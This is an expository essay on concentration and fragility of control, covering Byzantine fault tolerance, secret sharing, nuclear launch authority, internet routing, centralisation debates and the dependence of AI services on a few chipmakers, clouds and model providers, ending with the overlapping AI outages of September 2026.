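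If one of three generals is a traitor, they cannot guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and also act alike. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Lieutenant 2 may be lying, in which case Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. Or the commander may have sent conflicting orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages either way, and so must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander says so. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

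A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order the commander gave, and each then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and so make the same decision, retreating if there is no majority.

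Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Less harmful faults require fewer machines. If faulty machines only stop responding, and the others can detect this, m + 1 machines are enough because any answer that arrives is correct. If a faulty machine may give a wrong answer but gives everyone the same one, 2m + 1 are enough for a majority vote. A system therefore needs two, three or four machines to survive one fault, depending on the kind of fault.

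Designers can sometimes turn a harmful fault into a crash by making a machine switch itself off when it detects an error. NATS's flight-plan computers shut themselves down this way in 2023, which kept corrupt data from reaching controllers but soon left them without automatic flight plans.

Another remedy is to use signatures that nobody can forge. Lieutenants then cannot misreport an order, and Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But this guarantees only agreement, because the commander still chooses the order. If a treacherous commander sends everyone the same disastrous order, the loyal lieutenants carry it out together.

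### Splitting a key

Keeping a secret key in one well-guarded place makes it hard to steal, but one accident can destroy it. Copies protect it from accidents but give thieves more places to steal it from. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" (1979) opens with a problem about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary locks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and no two groups can lack the same one. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

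Shamir used a curve instead. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 1, and forms

q(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

The five pieces are the values of q at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine a curve of this type. For example, the holders of 10, 15 and 22 can see that their numbers rise by 5 and then by 7. Each step is 2 larger than the last, so the step before 5 is 3, and q(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. Two people cannot do this, because for every possible secret there is one such curve through their two points. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with only two pieces.

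Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1, which makes w and b equal. With five pieces and a threshold of three, if a fire destroyed two pieces and a thief copied two of the remaining three, the owners could still recover the secret but the thief could not. He also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

The scheme can also concentrate control again. In one of Shamir's examples, three pieces are enough to sign a company's cheques. Each executive has one piece, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. Anyone assessing such a scheme has to know both the threshold and how many pieces each person holds.

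Shamir's scheme has two further weaknesses. Tompa and Woll showed in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* that the original version does not protect against a participant who hands over a false piece, and they proposed a small change that does. The machine that signs the cheques in Shamir's example also has to rebuild the whole key briefly before destroying it, so someone who can tamper with the machine can get around the threshold.

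The managers of the internet's master key, or root key, use two thresholds. Routine use requires three of the seven volunteers at either of its two sites. Another seven people can help to recover the key if both sites are lost. *Secret Sharing*, a chapter on the cryptography involved, quotes Richard Lamb of ICANN, the organisation responsible for the key, as saying that any five of them would be enough. The higher threshold makes sense for a backup that the managers may never need. It makes theft harder, but three missing people could prevent a recovery.

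In April 2020 a single cause, the pandemic, stopped many of the volunteers from travelling, so some sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. The staff signed enough records for nine months instead of the usual three. This kept the system running, but for a while its protection against misuse depended more on one organisation.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear planners face the same choice with much higher stakes. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, described it to the US Senate as the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always be available if the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy would have a strong reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or be used without authority. If many officers can launch on their own, an enemy cannot prevent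 retaliation by killing the president, but any of those officers might launch in confusion.

The United States has moved back and forth between these risks. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948. Harry Truman wanted to prevent an eager general from using the bomb unnecessarily, and no locks existed at the time that could physically stop a general from doing so.

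Dwight Eisenhower worried more about being unable to respond. Warning systems were poor, and an order from the president might not have arrived in time. In 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. In 1961 John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned Kennedy that under these arrangements a subordinate could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

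Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 went further, calling for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. All the senior advisers who met Lyndon Johnson in October 1968 recommended changing these orders, and he did. Later governments gradually withdrew the remaining advance permissions, the last of them apparently in 1992. They could do so partly because better warning and communications had made it more likely that an order would arrive in time, which reduced how much "always" they had to give up for more "never".

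Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter control leads subordinates who find the rules too restrictive to invent ways around them that their superiors may not know about. An arrangement can then be less centralised than it looks on paper.

A line of succession makes paralysis much less likely while adding little risk of misuse. If a US president dies or cannot serve, the law passes the office to the vice-president and then to others. Only one person has authority at any time, whereas five people with copies of a key could each misuse it. Succession does depend on everyone knowing who the president is, which may be hard in the middle of an attack.

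Neither half of Feaver's dilemma covers a president who gives a reckless order, because the president has the authority to give it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that a president does not need the agreement of Congress or military advisers, and that those advisers must transmit the order. But other people have to carry it out, and the armed forces train them to refuse illegal orders. It is uncertain whether they would recognise one in the few minutes available.

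The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that earlier reforms tried to stop rogue commanders and mistakes, while current proposals try to stop a president from ordering an unwise first strike. One proposal would require other cabinet members to certify certain launch orders, which in the terms used here would raise w from 1 to at least 2. Feaver advises caution because such a change might have unintended effects and raises constitutional questions.

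If missiles are already on their way, there is little time to respond, and requiring a second person's consent to launch gives the enemy one more person to kill or cut off. A first strike rarely has such a deadline, so requiring consent only for first strikes would seem to carry much less risk. It could still weaken deterrence if the United States or its allies rely on the threat of using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war.

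### Routing authorities

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each of which announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. For a long time, routers accepted these announcements without checking them. *The Transition to BGP Security* (Goldberg, 2013) describes how, in March 2013, a network called Cyberbunker falsely announced a route to a server belonging to Spamhaus, an organisation that identifies sources of spam. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smallest range of addresses, so a false announcement can override a genuine one by covering a smaller range. A single network could therefore misdirect another's traffic even though nobody controlled the whole routing system.

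The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) reduces this problem with signed records of which network may announce which addresses. Five regional registries certify the addresses they allocate to internet providers, and the providers certify the addresses of their customers. A router can then reject an announcement that conflicts with the records.

Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013), in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, asked what would happen if the authorities were faulty, hacked or coerced. They found that an authority can revoke a certificate without the holder's consent. It can also target a single route that one of its customers has authorised. In their model, the American company Sprint certified Continental Broadband, which had authorised five routes. To invalidate one of them, Sprint could have revoked Continental's certificate, but this would have invalidated the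 other four as well and might have provoked an outcry. Sprint could instead have replaced the certificate with one that left out 256 addresses, chosen so that only the target route became invalid.

The North American registry could use these powers, through Sprint, to invalidate routes in Europe and the Middle East, although networks there have no vote in the registry and little legal recourse against it.

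The records also introduced a fragility. If one record goes missing while another still covers a larger range that includes the same addresses, routers classify the route that the missing record authorised as invalid, just as they would a hijacker's. Such a fault can sustain itself when the record for the route to a server is stored on that same server. A router that receives a damaged copy may reject the route, and it then cannot reach the server to download a good copy.

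Cooper and colleagues showed that the operator of a router cannot fully protect against both hijackers and errors or abuse by an authority. If the router drops every invalid route, it is protected against hijackers, but an authority's error or abuse can cut off a network. If the router prefers valid routes and uses an invalid one only when there is no alternative, it can usually still reach that network, but a false announcement for a smaller range of addresses will succeed.

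Their paper describes what authorities could do, but does not report that any had done it. At the time, the RPKI held less than 1% of the records they expected it to contain eventually. Records now cover more than half of all routes, so a mistake or a court order could affect many more networks. The same research group suggested a partial remedy in *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, 2014). They built tools that detect changes to the records that might take a network offline. These tools cannot prevent a revocation, but they make it harder to carry one out secretly.

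### Four combinations

Fragility and concentration can each occur without the other, as the table shows. How a system is classified depends on its purpose. For example, a president can prevent a nuclear launch by not ordering one, but this does not make the command system fragile, because its purpose is to carry out the president's decision.

| | Fragile: a small loss stops it | Robust: it can survive several losses |
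|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated: one party or a few can direct it** | Internet routing under the RPKI, where routers drop invalid routes. One authority can cut off a network, and so can one missing record. | US nuclear command. One person can order a launch, with successors and backup communications in case of an attack. |
| **Dispersed: directing it takes many** | The parliament of Poland–Lithuania under the *liberum veto*. No small group could pass a law, and one deputy could end a session. | The internet's root key. Using it takes at least three volunteers as well as staff, and either site can do the work if the other is lost. |

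## Arguments for and against putting control in one place

The United States deliberately gives one person control of its nuclear weapons, while the managers of the internet's root key deliberately divide control among volunteers. Either choice can make sense, because central control has real advantages as well as dangers. The case against it rests on four claims about a central authority:

- It lacks local knowledge.
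- Its mistakes reach everyone at once.
- It can silence the people who would correct it.
- Its position attracts people who want to abuse it.

Only the last claim requires bad intent. An honest and able planner can misjudge local conditions and apply the same mistake everywhere. Silencing can happen with or without it, since a leader may suppress bad news to stay in power or because they sincerely believe it is sabotage.

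### Ignorance, uniform error, silence and abuse

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind has all the facts that an economic plan needs. Those facts are scattered among separate people, whose knowledge is incomplete and often contradictory. One merchant knows which ship will sail half empty, and one manager knows which machine is about to wear out. Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know about the closure.

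His argument is strongest for facts that change quickly or that people find hard to put into words. It is weaker where a centre can measure what it needs to know, as Britain's grid operator does when balancing electricity supply and demand.

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments often reshape things to make them easier to measure. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of identical conifers, which officials could count easily. The first crop grew well, but the second did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott thought such schemes became human disasters only when planners trusted their own science too much, the state was willing to use force, and society was too weak to resist.

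A mistake in a central rule affects everyone the rule covers, just as a fault in the shared security product would affect all hundred hospitals in the earlier example. The mistake is also harder to notice, because no neighbouring district follows a different rule and gets better results.

A mistake lasts longer when no one speaks up about it. Amartya Sen, an economist who studied famines, observed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press had suffered a major famine. He thought newspapers and opposition parties made hunger too embarrassing for a government to ignore.

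Evidence on who seeks power is mixed. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a dictator needs subordinates who will do what decent people refuse to do, so the unscrupulous rise. In 2017, the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang reported an experiment in which Indian students rolled dice and earned money based on the results they claimed. Students who appeared to cheat more were more likely to want government jobs. A Danish team found the reverse in a similar experiment. Denmark has little corruption, so perhaps dishonest people seek a position mainly where they expect to profit from it.

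### China's famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China from 1959 to 1961, in the deadliest famine on record. The government had collectivised farming, banned private stores of grain and taken over the distribution of food. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, asked why so many people starved when the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. They estimate that in 1959 rural areas kept about 2,329 calories per person per day after the government had taken its share. Preventing deaths from hunger required about 804 calories. Some places must therefore have kept far less than others.

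To find out which, Meng and colleagues compared deaths with grain production in 19 provinces. Officials had falsified harvest figures at the time, so the researchers estimated each harvest from the weather, the land's suitability for grain, the land area and the rural population. As a further check, they studied 511 counties, where they judged the famine's severity by how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990.

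In ordinary years, death rates were about the same whether a province grew a lot of grain per person or a little. During the famine, more people died in the more productive provinces, the opposite of what a simple shortage would have produced.

Meng and colleagues trace this to procurement, the government's compulsory collection of grain. Officials set each region's delivery in advance, using harvest figures that were usually at least two years old, and took a larger share from regions they expected to produce more. They could not easily change the amount after a bad harvest. In an example from the study, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets deliveries so that everyone would eat about the same amount on average.

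| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | Gives 106 | Gives 29 | Receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, but region A falls below what it needs to survive. It is the better farming region, so it loses more tons in a 20% drop but still delivers the same amount. Dividing the actual harvest equally would have given each region 112 tons.

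Meng and colleagues then estimated how far each province's harvests from 1954 to 1964 fell short of what the government would have expected. Death rates were higher where the shortfall was larger. In what they call a crude calculation, they attribute 32% to 43% of the famine deaths to the rigid deliveries. Other causes, including the radical policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, would account for the rest. But those policies do not explain why productive regions suffered most, since local leaders there seem, if anything, to have pursued them less zealously.

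A 2010 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, called an earlier version of the paper a good applied study of Hayek and his teacher Ludwig von Mises. The description fits because a committee of about seven people made nearly all the decisions on procurement, and reliable harvest figures often took more than a year to compile. The same rule applied in every province, so the mistake affected them all, even if nobody intended peasants to starve.

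A purge in 1957 made matters worse by removing many of the statisticians who could have estimated the next harvests. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine, but the government ignored his warning in that year's procurement. Many leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen, or blamed any fall on weak enforcement of collective farming. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, when many of the victims had already died.

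However, listening to local officials would not have solved everything, because some understated harvests to keep grain for their villages and others overstated them to win promotion. Fixed targets gave officials less reason to lie, so the rigidity partly protected against false reports.

After the famine, China's government kept much the same system but reduced grain procurement from almost 30% of production in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. The country had no further famine. The extra margin loosened what Perrow would have called tight coupling, while the central government still decided how much grain to take.

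### FTX

Abuse for personal gain has little role in that explanation of the famine, but it was central at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. John Ray, who had earlier managed the remains of the energy company Enron, replaced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as chief executive that morning. Six days later, Ray told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. He said this failure included "the concentration of control in the hands of a very small group" of inexperienced and possibly compromised people.

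Ray sorted the companies into four groups. Bankman-Fried owned between 53% and 90% of the main company in each. About 600 outside investors shared a quarter of the company behind the international exchange, and no investor other than the founders held more than 2% of any group. Ray understood that many of the companies had never held a board meeting. The September accounts of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, included loans of $1 billion to him and $543 million to another founder. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

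Yet Ray also complained of too little centralisation. FTX had no central control of its cash, no accurate list of its bank accounts and no accounting department of its own. Bankman-Fried could direct the money without anyone knowing exactly where all of it was. Ray's staff could not compile a full list of employees either.

Ray therefore centralised the administration. He received all the corporate powers that Bankman-Fried gave up and began moving cash into central pools. But he answered to a bankruptcy court, and five independent directors joined the main companies. The customers needed someone to keep central records and someone else who could stop the person in charge.

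Ray wrote this within a week of arriving, when much was still unknown. One collapse cannot show how often founders with such control abuse it. It also doesn't show that the position attracted a dishonest person, because Bankman-Fried helped to create the position.

### Speed and clear responsibility

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. The fire services helping one another had incompatible radios, different names for the same equipment and separate chains of command. Afterwards they developed the Incident Command System, in which one commander sets the plan and each person takes orders from one supervisor. Emergency services across the United States now use it.

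Central command helps in firefighting because the right action for one crew depends on what the others do. If five crews each choose the best road to a fire, they may all choose the same one and leave another side of the fire unattended. When a fire moves quickly, it is usually better for every crew to follow a decent plan immediately than to wait an hour for an excellent one.

Central control can also make it clearer who is to blame. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that a single president would act with more energy than a council, whose members could hide their faults behind one another. Divided responsibility made it harder to assign blame at North Hyde, where the network companies could say that no rule had required them to find out how losing the substation would affect Heathrow.

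These are good reasons to centralise control of some tasks some of the time. An incident commander's authority ends with the incident. The Roman Republic likewise limited its emergency dictators to six months, until Sulla and later Julius Caesar held the office without that limit. Clear responsibility also helps only if someone can act on it, and at FTX no shareholder could outvote Sam Bankman-Fried, although everyone knew he ran the company.

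### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for central control is that when many parties can each act alone, the most optimistic one can decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth is more optimistic and goes ahead.

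The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction had judged the item to be worth less.

Suppose n parties each want to act only if a project would do good on balance, and each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If they err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

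P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the errors in each party's estimate of a project's value follow a bell curve, and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, so each party has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one party goes ahead is about 50% with four parties, 58% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. No party in this model is selfish, and their estimates are not too optimistic on average.

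The same problem arises in reverse if any party can block a project. The figures below, for five parties, compare a harmful project with one that is beneficial by the same amount.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One party, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of the five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
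| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The *liberum veto* in Poland–Lithuania was an extreme version of the last rule. When a project is harmful, choosing one party in advance to decide is much safer than letting anyone act, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. But a majority makes either mistake only about a fifth as often as a single decision-maker, so the argument supports collective decisions more strongly than control by one party.

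This advantage depends on the parties making errors independently. If all five rely on the same misleading report, they make the same mistake, and every rule in the table gives 16%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people would be less willing to act, or to block others, on their own judgement. They could share information, hold a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. Each of two parties should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four for one above 1 standard deviation. In 1974 American microbiologists followed something like the principle when they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after attendees at a February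 1975 conference agreed on safety guidelines.

The main objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, emphasises their concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. They answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders as well as those able to act. Ellsberg, for example, might have won a vote among the American public.

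Such a vote helps, but Ellsberg could not have held one without revealing the secret. His leak exposed bad news that the government was hiding. A strong norm against acting alone would discourage leaks like his and help preserve the kind of silence that made China's famine worse.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered an invention so dangerous that one mistaken or malicious user would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Few organisations can produce the materials for a nuclear weapon, and he asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one from household materials.

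Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have widely differing motives. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's paper, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

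A calculation like the one for the unilateralist's curse shows why ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose one person in 100 million tries to use such a weapon each year, which is 80 people in a world of eight billion. If the police have a 99% chance of stopping each of them, at least one succeeds in about 55% of years. To keep that figure below 1%, the police would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each person. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as one way to achieve this, along with a global authority strong enough to make every state take part. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but argues that the possibility is a reason to weigh the benefits of surveillance and global government as well as their dangers.

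Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. Governments have often abused surveillance, whereas nobody can measure the probability of an invention that nobody has made. But the absence of such an invention so far is weak evidence that none will come. The hypothesis seems to justify unusually strong control over particular dangerous materials and equipment. It would justify total surveillance only if these narrower measures failed and the danger exceeded that of giving someone such power.

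### Ways of dividing control

Critics of central control can also point to polycentric governance, in which many formally independent centres make decisions and adjust to one another, as an alternative to everyone acting alone. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, who studied this form of governance, and her colleagues compared American police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Small departments did at least as well as large ones on patrols and other direct services, although larger organisations had an advantage in specialised work such as running crime laboratories.

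She also studied how people manage shared resources without a central authority or private ownership. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers knew the land and could count one another's cows, and the rule lasted for centuries. One extra cow did little damage, so they had time to notice it and impose a fine. A weapon that one person could use to destroy a city would leave no such time, so polycentric governance answers Hayek's problem better than it answers Bostrom's.

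James Madison wanted a central government strong enough to act but divided within itself. In *The Federalist* No. 47 (1788), he called legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if those who held it were elected. In No. 51 he argued that each branch needs the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the others, because good character is not enough. Dividing power this way raises w, the size of the smallest group that can direct the whole government, without giving every citizen a veto.

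Madison's system of checks between branches guards mainly against abuse of power. If one political party controls every branch, its members may protect one another out of loyalty, and all the checks can fail at once, just as the wrong grease can stop both a pump and its backup. Madison also relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states, which adds a further check and leaves some decisions with people who know local conditions.

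Even the policing that Bostrom describes could follow Madison's plan. One agency could watch for dangerous activity, a court could authorise searches, and an independent inspector could publish any abuses. Each step would take time, so the agency might need the power to act first in an emergency and justify itself afterwards.

### A world with no outside

Bostrom uses the term singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a powerful AI. Some writers expect a single AI project to lead to one. A singleton could end wars and arms races and stop any country from releasing a dangerous technology. But no outside party could defeat it, shelter its critics or show its people that another system worked better.

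In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst form of centralised control, a totalitarian world government. War destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. The example of richer and freer countries also weakened those successors' faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would face neither foreign armies nor comparison with freer countries, and better surveillance and longer lives for its leaders might remove the remaining threats to its rule.

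Caplan guessed that a world totalitarian government had a 5% chance of arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. The gap reflects how much he thought the risk depended on whether there were still independent countries outside such a government's control.

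A singleton with Madison's separation of powers would be much safer than a dictatorship, but it would have to keep those checks working indefinitely. Suppose any government has a 10% chance per century of losing its checks. Suppose also that a country that loses them has a 50% chance per century of recovering them, through the pressure and example of other countries, while a singleton never recovers them. After a thousand years, the chance of having working checks is about 83% for the country and 35% for the singleton.

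However, rival countries may also destroy civilisation in a war, which the singleton would prevent. If that risk is 5% per century, the chance that civilisation survives the thousand years with the country's checks intact is about 50%. At 10% per century, it falls to 29%, and the singleton does better. If losing all checks forever is as bad as losing civilisation, these invented figures make the two options equal at about 8% per century. If losing civilisation is worse, the break-even risk is lower.

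## AI systems as a shared point of failure

A singleton is still hypothetical, but many organisations already depend on the same few AI systems. Most of these systems use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A bank and a hospital may unknowingly use the same model because each bought different software that relies on it. Both could then lose service at the same time or make the same mistake. Either would be a problem of fragility, even if the model's owner behaved well.

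### From lithography to chatbots

Manufacturers make the most advanced chips by printing patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this, and it gets their mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals, including Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres. AI developers rent these chips, or buy their own, to train models and then run those models for customers.

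The table gives the concentration at each step, with the HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. The chip figure is TrendForce's estimate of contract manufacturers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The cloud figures are Synergy Research Group's for the same quarter. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated the shares of business spending on language models in late 2025.

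| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI | Would losing the largest stop AI services that day? | Would it stop the building of new capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | No | Yes, for factories that need new machines |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 71% | Over 5,000 | No | Mostly |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | At least 1,410 | Only services that run there | No |
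| Models sold to businesses | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 | Only services that use its models | No |

ASML is a single point of failure for expanding advanced chipmaking. It delivered prototypes of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using the machines in mass production only about 2019, so replacing ASML would take many years. If ASML closed tomorrow, however, chatbots would keep answering questions, and its existing machines would keep working until they needed parts or repairs that nobody else could supply.

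TSMC is close to a single point of failure for new AI chips. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but they have far less capacity, and a chip designed for one company's process must be redesigned for another's. If TSMC stopped production, chips already in data centres would keep working for years. After an earthquake of about magnitude 7.4 in April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70% of its equipment was working again within ten hours. This suggests it can withstand a considerable shock, though a war or blockade would be a very different test.

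Further down the chain there are more alternatives, but less time to switch to them. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so Nvidia is not a single point of failure for the whole industry. Customers can also change models fairly quickly. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to just over half that two years later. Although the HHI is much lower at this end of the chain, a company whose software calls one model in one data centre can still lose service within seconds. This is because a backup is useful only if it meets the earlier condition, s ≤ τ, and someone waiting for a chatbot's reply cannot wait months for a replacement, as chip buyers often can.

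### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three of the best-known AI services failed on the same morning in September 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and SpaceXAI's Grok. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) show that the outages overlapped. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that individual outages were common but that it was unusual for all three services to be down together.

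| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | Fix in place at 8:17 a.m., then more errors | A routing error |

Some users also reported trouble with Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's cloud records. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported no major failure. This makes a breakdown of a large shared cloud less likely, though a smaller shared dependency might have failed without appearing on any public status page.

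SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic was an obvious candidate because in May it had announced an agreement to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, the city where the failure occurred. The data centre holds more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But when Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not said whether the two outages were related.

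If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran somewhere else. Musk had said that his company had moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer centre also in Memphis. A single failure could still have hit both companies if the centres shared equipment or a power supply, or if Grok still used part of Colossus 1. SpaceXAI did not say in its statement which centre had failed.

The order of events does not settle the matter either. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but the times it reports show Claude's errors starting seven minutes earlier. A gap that small means little, because a company may notice a fault some minutes after it starts and then round the time.

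The symptoms are slightly more informative. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), an automated summary, Claude's users received error 529, which means the service is overloaded. Losing one of several data centres would have that effect, because the others would have to take on its work. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which might explain why most Claude models recovered while a few of the most advanced had problems for longer. But Claude had similar trouble without any reported failure in Memphis. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018* (2026) records errors lasting 2 hours 46 minutes on 29 July, and its *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) records a disruption of 3 hours 24 minutes on 24 August.

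How surprising would a coincidence be? Suppose each service has two three-hour outages a month, at random times and for unrelated reasons. If L is the length of an outage and λ is the number of outages per hour, the chance that a given Claude outage overlaps with both of the others, all at one moment, is about

3L²λ² = 3 × 3² × (2/720)² ≈ 0.02%

The chance that it overlaps with a ChatGPT outage alone is about 2Lλ, or 1.7%. If engineers make most of their changes during weekday working hours, outages will cluster then. If all outages fell within 220 hours a month, these figures would rise to about 0.2% and 5.5%. Either way, a shared cause for Claude and Grok would make the morning much less surprising, because only ChatGPT's failure would then have to be a coincidence. These figures are rough, and people look for explanations only on days that already seem strange.

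ChatGPT's failure looks more independent of the others. It began over an hour after them, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that users saw error 404, which means a server cannot find the requested page. That fits a routing error better than a shortage of capacity. OpenAI had also made routing mistakes that summer. OpenAI (2026) explained that a configuration change on 14 July sent too much traffic to too few machines and made ChatGPT unavailable to some users for about 40 minutes.

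ITPro mentions another theory, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, and a surge can expose a routing fault that would otherwise do little harm. But OpenAI did not mention a surge, and WIRED reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed an outside source.

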